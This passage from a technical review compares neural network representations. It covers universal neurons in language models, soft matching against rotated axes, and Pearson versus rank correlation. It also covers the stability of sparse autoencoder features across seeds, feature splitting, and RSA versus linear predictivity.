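Here j runs over the neurons of copy m, and j′ over the random mixtures of its neurons. With 98,304 candidates and 100 million independent tokens, the highest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.0005. The baseline therefore mainly removes agreement that a random direction in the same layer would also have, rather than correcting for sampling noise.

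Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but three models are too few to tell.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, and theirs is strict. A neuron whose best match in the other copies has a correlation of 0.8, against a baseline of 0.35, would not count, although it has a recognisable counterpart. The low percentages are evidence that very close matches are rare, but weaker evidence that the remaining 95% to 99% of neurons are unrelated to any in the other copies.

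The matches were consistent across copies. A neuron's best correlation was higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one by an average of 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 across universal neurons. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths, even though the search covered every layer.

Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had clear interpretations. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Many of the word neurons had near-duplicates within the same model. One-to-one matching would leave some of these without a good match if the models had different numbers of duplicates,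 but taking the best match for each neuron separately avoids this problem.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them, which removes their effect on the rest of the model, significantly increased prediction error, so the neurons that match across models contribute to the models' predictions.

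### Soft matching and rotated axes

For networks of different widths, Khosla and Williams' soft matching score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ r(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the non-negative weight that joins neuron i in one network to neuron j in the other. If the networks have N and M neurons, the weights of each neuron in the first must add up to 1/N, and those of each neuron in the second to 1/M. With equal widths, the score equals the average correlation after one-to-one matching.

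Suppose one network has two independent neurons, and another has exact copies of them plus a third, unrelated neuron. Each neuron in the small network has a total weight of 1/2, but its copy can receive only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 goes to the unrelated neuron. The soft matching score is 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67. Semi-matching gives 1 in one direction and 0.67 in the other.

Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether training leads different networks to similar axes (the *convergent basis hypothesis*) or to similar subspaces with arbitrarily rotated axes (the *arbitrary basis hypothesis*). They applied fractional powers of a random rotation, Q^α, to one network's activations, with α running from 0 (the original axes) to 1 (the full rotation). The advantage of the original axes shrank gradually as α increased, in both early and late layers of convolutional image networks. This at least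 partly supports the convergent basis hypothesis.

Gurnee and colleagues read the evidence differently, citing *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* for the finding that networks "do not converge to a unique basis". The two findings are compatible, because axes can agree better than chance without being the same. A comparison with random rotations shows only whether the axes agree at all. To judge how much they agree, one also needs the best score that a rotation could achieve.

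In de Varda and colleagues' study of residual streams, the fitted rotation provides such a ceiling. It beat the original axes on held-out data for all 12 models and every target.

Two copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds matched each other better than either matched a different model, with an average correlation of 0.30, but a random rotation lowered that correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs. A shared architecture and training set therefore seem to have made the models' spaces more similar without making their axes much more similar.

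De Varda and colleagues also matched the models' units to brain activity, recorded with fMRI while people read the same sentences, and to linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. Rotating the models' axes reduced the average correlation with brain activity from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It reduced the average correlation with linguistic features by between 0.018 and 0.054. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict the linguistic features from all the units together. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer units with the original axes than with rotated ones. These effects are small but consistent in direction.

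The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi doesn't predict this preference, because the residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may come from Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. If Adam makes a residual dimension get most of its input from a few MLP neurons, and those neurons recur across models, the residual dimension will partly recur too. The timing fits this explanation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, universal MLP neurons appear early in training, and de Varda and colleagues saw the largest increase in the residual stream's preference after about 30,000 of 143,000 training steps. But the two results come from different models, and neither study tested the explanation directly.

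Networks for vision and hearing seem to share their axes more than language models do. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the responses of single neurons are arbitrary or privileged. According to de Varda and colleagues' summary of the later journal article, the original axes in convolutional networks and in human sensory areas come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do. De Varda and colleagues speculate that language requires the same units to serve many purposes. But the studies also measured different parts of the networks, and one would expect the weakest axes in the residual stream. Comparing image networks with the MLP neurons of language models would be fairer.

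Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) criticise this literature in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* for typically relying on a handful of models, one dataset, one measure and a single checkpoint after training. Their study covers dozens of vision models and thousands of pairs of layers. The criticism applies to Li and colleagues' four networks and to much of Gurnee and colleagues' work, so the exact percentages reported by these two groups may not hold for other models.

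### What a gap between matching and regression means

If matching gives a low score and regression a high one, the usual interpretation is that the networks share a space but use different axes. The gap can be very large in wide layers. Suppose one layer of 768 neurons is a random rotation of another, and activations vary equally in every direction. Regression gives an R² of 1, but each neuron's correlation with its best match averages only about 0.12.

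Matching and regression scores should be on the same scale before they are compared. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49, so a matching score of 0.7 and a regression R² of 0.5 are nearly equal. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, avoid this problem by scoring soft matching, the best rotation and an unrestricted linear map in the same way. They fit each map on part of the data and report the average correlation between predicted and actual unit responses on the rest, which shows how much the score improves as the constraints on the map are loosened.

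Regression can predict a neuron better than any single matched neuron does, even when the two layers' axes don't differ in any useful sense. Suppose every neuron in both layers is the sum of one shared feature and its own independent noise, and the feature and noise have equal variance. Any two neurons then have a correlation of 0.5. But if the source layer has ten of these neurons, regression can average out much of their noise, and its prediction has a correlation of 0.67 with the target neuron.

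Near-duplicates can distort the rotation test too. In this example, the best rotation puts the average of the ten neurons on one axis and also reaches 0.67. Even a random rotation typically gives a best match of about 0.63, above the original 0.5. Duplicate neurons can therefore make shared axes harder to detect, and this averaging could explain some of the gap that de Varda and colleagues found between the original axes and the best rotation.

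Differences in width also produce gaps. In the earlier example of two neurons and three, the soft matching score is 0.67, even though each neuron in the smaller network has an exact copy in the larger one and regression from the larger network therefore predicts the smaller one perfectly. Running the regression in both directions would reveal this. Overfitting can also create a gap if the analyst scores the regression on the data used to fit it.

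A *high* matching score doesn't prove that the layers share axes either. Suppose the two layers of 768 neurons vary in only ten directions, all equally strong, and one layer is again a random rotation of the other. Each layer's neurons then lie in a ten-dimensional space, so every neuron closely resembles some neuron in the other layer, and the average best match is about 0.85. Scoring randomly rotated axes helps detect this. If they also score 0.85, the match is due to the layer's low dimensionality rather than a preference for particular neurons.

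The best evidence that two networks share axes is a matching score clearly above that of random rotations and close to that of the best rotation, with all scores measured on held-out inputs. Convolutional image networks seem to come fairly close to this. In language models, the residual streams score only slightly above random rotations. In the MLP layers, a few neurons match closely, but most don't.

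### Why these studies use Pearson's coefficient

Nearly all of this evidence rests on Pearson correlation. One reason is that Pearson correlation can be used with rotations and regression as well as matching. If each neuron's activations are centred and scaled to length one, the squared distance between two neurons is 2 − 2r, so maximising the total correlation is the same as minimising the squared error. Matching, rotation and an unrestricted linear map can then all minimise the same error under progressively looser constraints. This doesn't work for rank correlation, because a rotation mixes the neurons' values, and the ranks of a mixture can't be worked out from the ranks of its parts.

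Another likely reason for using Pearson's coefficient instead of rank correlation is that it takes less computation. Gurnee and colleagues' data for one copy of GPT2-medium amounts to almost 10 trillion activations. Pearson's coefficient needs only running totals, which a program can update as it reads the text, while exact ranks require sorting 100 million values for every neuron. But with a random sample of a million tokens, the highest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.005, so rank correlation on a sample would be practical for all but the rarest features.

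Replacing Pearson correlation with rank correlation would probably change the results least for non-universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that the inputs to the activation function are close to normally distributed for most of these neurons. If the inputs of two such neurons are jointly normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

The universal neurons, by contrast, have inputs that are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of neurons that detect a rare feature. Two such neurons could detect the same feature and still have a Spearman correlation near zero, as in the earlier example of 10 strong responses among 1,000 inputs. A search using rank correlation might therefore miss many of the clearest matches.

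GELU makes this worse because it isn't monotonic. An input of −0.75 gives an output of −0.17, but an input of −3 gives −0.004. Among tokens on which a neuron is inactive, a more negative input can therefore rank higher after the activation function. For these neurons, it is better to compute rank correlation from their values before GELU.

Rank correlation would be more useful where Pearson's coefficient depends heavily on a few extreme inputs that have little to do with the feature of interest. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was a punctuation mark or special token, because in most of the models these had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the alignment scores. Rank correlation would have limited the influence of these tokens without anyone having to identify them. It could also find matches that Pearson's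 coefficient understates, such as neurons whose activations rise with a token's position along differently shaped curves. Matching the same neurons with both coefficients would show how many of the reported matches depend on the choice of coefficient, and the pairs on which the two disagree would be worth inspecting.

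## Comparing sparse autoencoder features

Few MLP neurons in language models have close counterparts in retrained copies. One possible reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained on the activations of one layer, that re-expresses them in a larger set of dimensions called features. Researchers hope that each feature follows one concept. If h is the layer's activation vector for one token, the SAE computes

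z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some SAEs use ReLU for σ and penalise the sum of the activations. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries of z. Each feature has a row of W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A comparison can therefore use either the features' activations or their directions.

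Researchers often compare SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Some hope that an SAE can list all the features a model uses, which might make it possible to check safety properties, such as that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this assumes there is one correct list. The comparison also matters in practice, because labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work and the labels carry over to a retrained SAE only if the features do.

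### What the zeros do to each correlation

Suppose two features are active on the same 10 of 1,000 tokens and zero on the rest. On those 10 tokens, in order, the first feature's activations run from 1 to 10 and the second's from 10 to 1. The table compares this pair with three others.

| Pair of features | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens, same strengths, zeros elsewhere | 1.00 | 1.00 |
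| Same tokens, opposite strengths, zeros elsewhere | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Five of ten tokens in common, all strengths 1, zeros elsewhere | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Same tokens, same strengths, tiny independent noise elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the 990 zeros are tied and share the average rank 495.5, while the active tokens have ranks 991 to 1,000. Reversing the strengths moves an active token by at most nine places, which is negligible next to the gap of about 500 between active and inactive tokens. Spearman's coefficient therefore depends almost entirely on whether the features are active on the same tokens. Pearson's coefficient also depends on the strengths, so it falls to roughly 220/385 of its earlier value, because the products of the two features' strengths on each token now sum to 220 instead of 385.

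The last row repeats the earlier example of rare-feature neurons. Even noise a millionth the size of the real responses breaks the ties between the zeros, which brings Spearman's coefficient close to zero.

Some programs break ties by ranking tied values in the order in which they appear. With this method, two features that are active on ten tokens each, with none in common, have a Spearman correlation of about 0.96, because almost all the zeros get the same ranks in both columns. Breaking ties at random gives 0.03 even for a perfect match. Rank correlation between SAE features is meaningful only if the values are taken after σ, where the zeros are exact, and tied values get their average rank.

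Another option is to correlate the features only on tokens where they are active, but the result depends on whether both must be active or only one. If both must be active, the pair with opposite strengths has a correlation of −1, which correctly shows that the strengths disagree, but this ignores every token on which only one feature is active. Including tokens on which either feature is active leaves out only those on which both are inactive. Because the features agree on those tokens, leaving them out can make a partial match look like a negative relation. For example, if the pair with five tokens in common responds with a strength of 1 on half of its tokens and slightly varied strengths on the other half, its correlation over the 15 tokens is about −0.5.

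Reporting two numbers makes the comparison between two features clearer. The Jaccard index measures whether they detect the same tokens. It is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. A correlation over the jointly active tokens measures whether they respond with similar strengths. This correlation requires a lot of text, because a feature active on 0.2% of tokens is active only about 100 times in 50,000 tokens.

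### Matching features by their activations

Activations are the natural choice for comparing SAEs from different language models, because the models' decoder directions lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. In an early example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) compared individual features from two one-layer models by the correlation of their activations. *Towards Universality* (2024) did the same for models with different architectures: Pythia, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention. For each of 24,576 features in a Pythia SAE, it computed the highest Pearson correlation with any feature in a Mamba SAE over one million tokens.

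Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activations correlated most with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

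They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, treating each feature as a row, with two measures. SVCCA is a version of CCA that first discards directions with little variance, and RSA here tests whether features that lie far apart in one model have partners that lie far apart in the other. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. Groups of features about one subject often matched well too. For example, 24 features related to emotions in two Pythia models had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings.

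These results show that features with correlated activations also tend to have related arrangements of directions, which is informative because the directions weren't used to pair the features. They don't show that whole dictionaries match, since about 80% of the pairs were missing. Correlated activations also don't guarantee similar arrangements. Lan and colleagues report that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 may have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

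Another weakness is the small amount of text, which was 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma in Lan and colleagues' work. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) found that about 16% of the features in a different Pythia SAE were active on at most 54 tokens per million. Such a feature would be active fewer than twice, on average, in 30,000 tokens. Two features that are each active only once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1. Requiring a common keyword does little to exclude these pairs, because the token that produced the correlation can also supply the keyword.

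### Do retrained SAEs find the same directions?

Two SAEs trained on the same layer have feature directions in the same space, so researchers can compare these directions by cosine similarity without running any text through the model. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features one-to-one by their encoder vectors, and again by their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

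Both conditions are useful. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a partner even when the cosines are only moderate, because each matching picks the best available option. A cosine of 0.7, however, is far above the best chance match, which is about 0.15 for 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions.

Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one were absent from all the others. Many of these features had good explanations, so a single SAE probably misses a number of interpretable features.

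Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose a pairwise MCC for dictionaries, which matches decoder directions one to one and averages the absolute cosine between them. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This score isn't comparable to MCC scores elsewhere, which use correlations between activations.

A score of 0.80 and a share of 42% are closer than they look, because the score is an average. If 42% of features had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, the average would already be 0.69. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder, chose each SAE's settings to maximise the score, and used smaller SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to agree more. Taking absolute values is also questionable. SAE activations can't be negative, so a feature with the opposite direction has the opposite effect on the reconstruction and should not count as a match.

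Their score tracks similarity in meaning. They asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched features' explanations from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines to 8.3 for those with the highest. Common features also matched better than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the least.

Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must agree up to reordering and rescaling. It requires exactly k active features per input, perfect reconstruction, distinct outputs for distinct sparse activations, and a sufficiently varied set of inputs. The theorem constructs a set of k·C(d, k)² inputs, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16,384 features and 64 active, that is more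 than 10³⁶⁰ inputs. Far fewer inputs may be enough for agreement, but the theorem can't explain why real SAEs agree, because they are trained on far smaller sets and reconstruct their inputs imperfectly.

SAEs can have low agreement with one another even when their features are accurate. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against one another. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice among several good matches for each true feature. The scoring also contributes, because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matched SAE features, while the comparison between SAEs includes the rest.

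Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of individual features, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the others, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares SAE types with similar numbers of active features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

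| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Training for longer helped only up to a point, with about 8% of the TopK features still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Removing the unstable features increased GPT-2's prediction error much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable, but many still got plausible explanations. Checking agreement between seeds can therefore expose a failure that explanations alone would miss.

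Paulo and Belrose likewise found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. One likely reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were rarely active and contributed little to the average. The table also shows that ReLU's greater stability came with worse reconstruction, so agreement between seeds alone is a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

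Duplicates can raise agreement too. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested several versions of a method for learning dictionaries of 12,288 directions from an image model. One version had an average decoder cosine of 0.84 between seeds, but only 25% of its directions were active and not near-copies of others. The full method produced a better dictionary, with virtually no duplicates, but had a lower average cosine of 0.78.

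### Similar directions, different activations

Two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction on different tokens. They can also be active on the same tokens and add different directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines the two kinds of similarity in one formula. Let zₜ and z′ₜ be two features' activations on token t, and d and d′ their decoder directions, scaled to length one. On each token, the features add zₜd and z′ₜd′. The squared difference between these contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

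Σₜ ‖z′ₜd′ − zₜd‖² / Σₜ ‖zₜd‖² = 1 + r² − 2rcq

Here c is the cosine between the directions, q is the cosine between the two columns of activations, and r is the length of the second column divided by that of the first. For rarely active features, q is almost the same as Pearson's correlation, because the column means are close to zero.

If the columns have equal length, the error is 2(1 − cq). Two features with c = q = 0.9 have an error of 0.38. A pair that just reaches the usual threshold of c = 0.7 has an error of 0.6 even if the activations are identical. If the features with opposite strengths from the first example have the same direction, their error is 0.86, although their Spearman correlation is 1.00.

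Li tested whether matched SAE features have the same effect on an image encoder's output, using DINOv2 and SigLIP. The three settings differed in the encoder, the layer or the number of features, and each had five SAEs. In each setting, Li tested 2,560 pairs of features matched by decoder cosine. For each pair, Li removed one feature's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change in its output. The pair passed if removing the other feature instead reproduced this change with a relative squared error of at most 0.25.

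In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. High cosines were necessary but not sufficient for passing. In the setting with the fewest passes, 512 pairs had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, and 208 of these failed. Li also kept every decoder direction in an SAE but swapped the encoder vectors between features. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed.

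The formula predicted the outcomes better than a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. Predicting a pass whenever the formula's error was at most 0.25 gave 23 to 34 wrong predictions per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosine rule. Li added the formula after seeing the first results, but it kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of features. It can still fail, because later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a separate set of images.

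Choi and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity in four vision and language models. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Across 36 configurations, ConSDL's matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between their directions and an average correlation of 0.78 between their activations. The corresponding averages for six SAE types were about 0.71 and 0.57. The methods also ranked differently on the two measures. MP-SAE came close to ConSDL on directions but was much worse on activations, while ReLU and TopK SAEs did comparatively well on activations and worse on directions.

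Encoder errors explain part of the difference. In synthetic data with 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.98, but its activations correlated at only 0.83 with the true ones. Choi and colleagues kept the directions fixed and recalculated the activations by optimisation, which raised the correlation to 0.98. A low activation correlation between two SAEs can therefore mean they learned the same features but estimated their strengths poorly.

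Features from different kinds of data can show the opposite pattern, with similar activations but different directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) trains separate SAEs on image and text embeddings in a shared space. It groups pairs of image and text features by how strongly their activations correlate on matching images and texts, then measures the distance between the two directions in each pair. If the image and text embeddings represented concepts identically, the most correlated pairs would have distances near zero.

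### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a broad feature in one SAE corresponds to several narrower features in another, especially a larger one. Suppose one SAE has a feature that is active with strength 1 on 100 of 10,000 tokens, all of them about dogs. A larger SAE has four features for different breeds, each active with strength 1 on a different 25 of those tokens. The broad feature has a correlation of 0.50 with each of the four, by either Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient, so none is a good match. But the four features add up to exactly the broad one, so regressing it on them gives an R² of 1.

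Splitting one feature evenly into k narrower ones lowers each one's correlation with the original to about 1/√k. One-to-one matching lowers the score further, because all but one of the narrower features must pair with an unrelated feature.

Choi and colleagues found a real example, in which their method learned one feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary and six related ones, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles, in a dictionary four times the size. Each of the six had a cosine between 0.65 and 0.75 with the original feature, and about 0.5 with the other five. If the average cosine with the original was 0.70, the sum of the six directions has a cosine of about 0.92 with it. The larger dictionary still represented the broad direction, but across six features, some of which a threshold of 0.7 would reject. Unlike the four breeds, these features often responded to the same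 images, with Jaccard indices of 0.32 to 0.50.

A related effect is absorption, which Paulo and Belrose illustrate with a feature for words that start with L. If the SAE also has a feature for "lion", the general feature may not activate on that word. Another SAE's general feature might still activate on it. Regression could account for this difference by adding the "lion" feature with a positive weight.

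Regression must be *sparse* to reveal any of this. An SAE that reconstructs its layer well satisfies h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where b is the decoder's constant term. For any vector w,

w · h ≈ w · b + Σⱼ zⱼ (w · dⱼ)

An SAE approximately reconstructs a layer's activations as a weighted sum of its features, so every linear function of those activations, even one along a random direction, is also close to a weighted sum of the features. Another SAE's feature is a linear function of the same activations, followed by an activation function σ that sets most of its values to zero. Unrestricted regression can therefore predict that feature fairly well even if the two SAEs' features don't correspond. The problem is worse when comparing decoder directions, because a weighted sum of 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space can normally reproduce any vector exactly.

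Adding a Lasso penalty to the regression shows how many features are needed for the prediction. For the four breeds, a penalty of λ = 0.1 on standardised features leaves four weights of about 0.4 and an R² of about 0.96. One large weight would indicate a one-to-one match, and hundreds of small ones would be weak evidence of any relation. The penalty also limits how fine a split Lasso can detect. If the broad feature had split evenly into 100 parts, each would have a correlation of 0.1 with it, and the same penalty would set all their weights to zero.

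Linear regression cannot capture some combinations of values. Joshi and colleagues describe a code that stores a voltage V as two values, a₁ and a₂, with V = √(a₁² + a₂²). If both values vary symmetrically around zero, no weighted sum of them predicts V.

Li tested whether combinations of features could replace missing matches in the image encoders. One method added up to eight features from the second SAE, choosing at each step the one that most reduced the error. Another used ridge regression on all of the second SAE's features. In each of the three settings, at most five more pairs passed with the first method than with single matches, and 41 to 62 more passed with ridge regression. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with weak matches, and no more than 11 of these passed with ridge regression. The splitting of one feature into a few therefore explains very little of the disagreement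 between these SAEs.

This seems to conflict with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features rarely reappear individually across seeds but together occupy nearly the same subspace with every seed. That subspace has fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by stable features. In a synthetic test with 100 true features, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently in each run.

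The two findings are compatible because a common subspace concerns only directions. To reproduce a feature's effect, a combination of features must also be active on the right tokens with the right strengths, and two SAEs that divide a plane differently may have no features that do this. Li also compared SAEs of equal size, whereas splitting is most likely between a small dictionary and a large one. Testing SAEs of different sizes in the same way would better measure how often a few narrow features can replace a broad one.

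## Comparing whole representations by distances or by prediction

Many comparisons are between whole representations and don't need to find a feature in a particular dimension. A neuroscientist may only want to know whether a network's layer and a brain area organise the same pictures in a similar way, even though one has 768 units and the other has thousands of voxels (the small volumes of tissue whose activity a scanner records). Two common methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between inputs in each representation, and linear predictivity, which extends regression to every dimension of the target. RSA often uses rank correlation too, but ranks distances between inputs instead of the values of a dimension.

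### From activations to distances

RSA has three steps:

1. Give both systems the same n inputs and record their representations.
2. In each system, compute the distance between the rows of every pair of inputs, and put the results in a distance table with n rows and n columns.
3. List the n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of each table, in the same order, and correlate the two lists.

If D(X)ᵢⱼ is the distance between inputs i and j in representation X, the score is

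RSA(X, Y) = corr( D(X)ᵢⱼ, D(Y)ᵢⱼ ) over all pairs i < j

The researcher has to choose both the distance between rows and the correlation between tables, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Common distances are the Euclidean distance and the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two rows. The correlation between the tables can be Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's.

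The four pictures of a disc from the start of the report form six pairs, so each network has six distances. Network B swaps network A's two dimensions and rescales them by different amounts, while network D stores the sum and difference of network A's dimensions.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.24 | 10.8 | 3.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.83 | 20.4 | 4.00 |
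| 1 and 4 | 3.00 | 30.0 | 4.24 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.41 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.83 | 20.4 | 4.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.24 | 10.8 | 3.16 |

Every distance in D is 1.41 times the corresponding distance in A, so RSA gives A and D a perfect score, although one-to-one matching gave them only 0.71. For A and B, one-to-one matching gave a perfect score, but RSA with Pearson's coefficient gives 0.77 because B exaggerates differences in radius. Spearman's coefficient gives 1 here because the six distances have the same order in both networks. With more pictures, the unequal scales would usually change that order.

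The number of distances grows quickly with the number of inputs, so 200 inputs give 19,900 distances. Each input contributes to 199 of them, so the distances are not independent, and standard errors that assume independence don't apply. A permutation baseline for RSA has to shuffle the inputs in one system and rebuild the list of distances, instead of shuffling the distances themselves.

### Ranking distances is different from ranking values

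Applying the same strictly increasing function to every distance in a table, such as squaring Euclidean distances, doesn't change the RSA score computed with Spearman's coefficient. But a monotonic function applied to one dimension of the representation can change the score, because it can change which inputs are farthest apart.

In the earlier example, one network responds to five inputs with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other responds with 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000. Their responses have a rank correlation of 1, but the distances between inputs are ordered differently. Inputs 1 and 4 are farther apart than inputs 4 and 5 in the first network (3 versus 1) but closer together in the second (999 versus 9,000). Over all ten pairs of inputs, the two networks' distances have a Spearman correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson correlation of 0.46.

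Using Spearman's coefficient in RSA therefore only partly allows for nonlinear responses. It helps when one system's distances are a monotonic function of the other's, but it cannot correct for a nonlinear transformation applied to each dimension separately.

### What each method ignores

For whole populations, linear predictivity is the average fit of the earlier regressions over all the target dimensions.

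The table shows which changes to a representation leave each score the same. The entries for linear predictivity apply to changes in the source representation, using least-squares regression with unlimited inputs.

| Change | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, correlation distance | Linear predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the dimensions | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all dimensions by one positive constant | Same | Same | Same |
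| Rotating the axes | Same | Can change | Same |
| Rescaling each dimension separately | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Adding a different constant to each dimension | Same | Can change | Same |
| Raising all of one input's activations equally | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Applying a monotonic function to each dimension | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Adding unrelated dimensions | Can change | Can change | Same |

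Rotation can change the correlation distance between two rows, although Wu and colleagues define RSA with this distance and describe it as unaffected by rotation. The correlation between two rows depends on each row's average over the dimensions, and rotation can change that average. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, so their correlation distance is 1.5. A rotation can turn them into (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6, which have a correlation of 0 and a distance of 1. The effect may be small in a wide layer, because the average is only one direction among many, but it can be large when there are few dimensions.

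RSA also fits no weights, so extra dimensions can't make it overfit. Kornblith and colleagues' limit for very wide layers does not apply to RSA, because RSA is not invariant to every invertible linear map. The drawback is that every dimension contributes to the distances in proportion to its scale, even if it is unrelated to the other system.

### Choosing between two explanations of a response

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, compared how well regression and RSA identify which of two sets of features produced a response. They simulated the data, so they knew the right answer.

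In each simulation, Gao and colleagues gave 200 stimuli 20 features each and generated one response per stimulus from these features, with added noise. They then built a rival set by replacing five features with new random values that kept the same correlations with the other features. For regression, they chose the set with the higher adjusted R², which corrects R² for the number of predictors. Both sets had 20 features, so plain R² would have led to the same choices. For RSA, they chose the set whose distances correlated better with the absolute differences between responses. They ran 1,000 simulations per condition and counted how often they chose the original set with each method.

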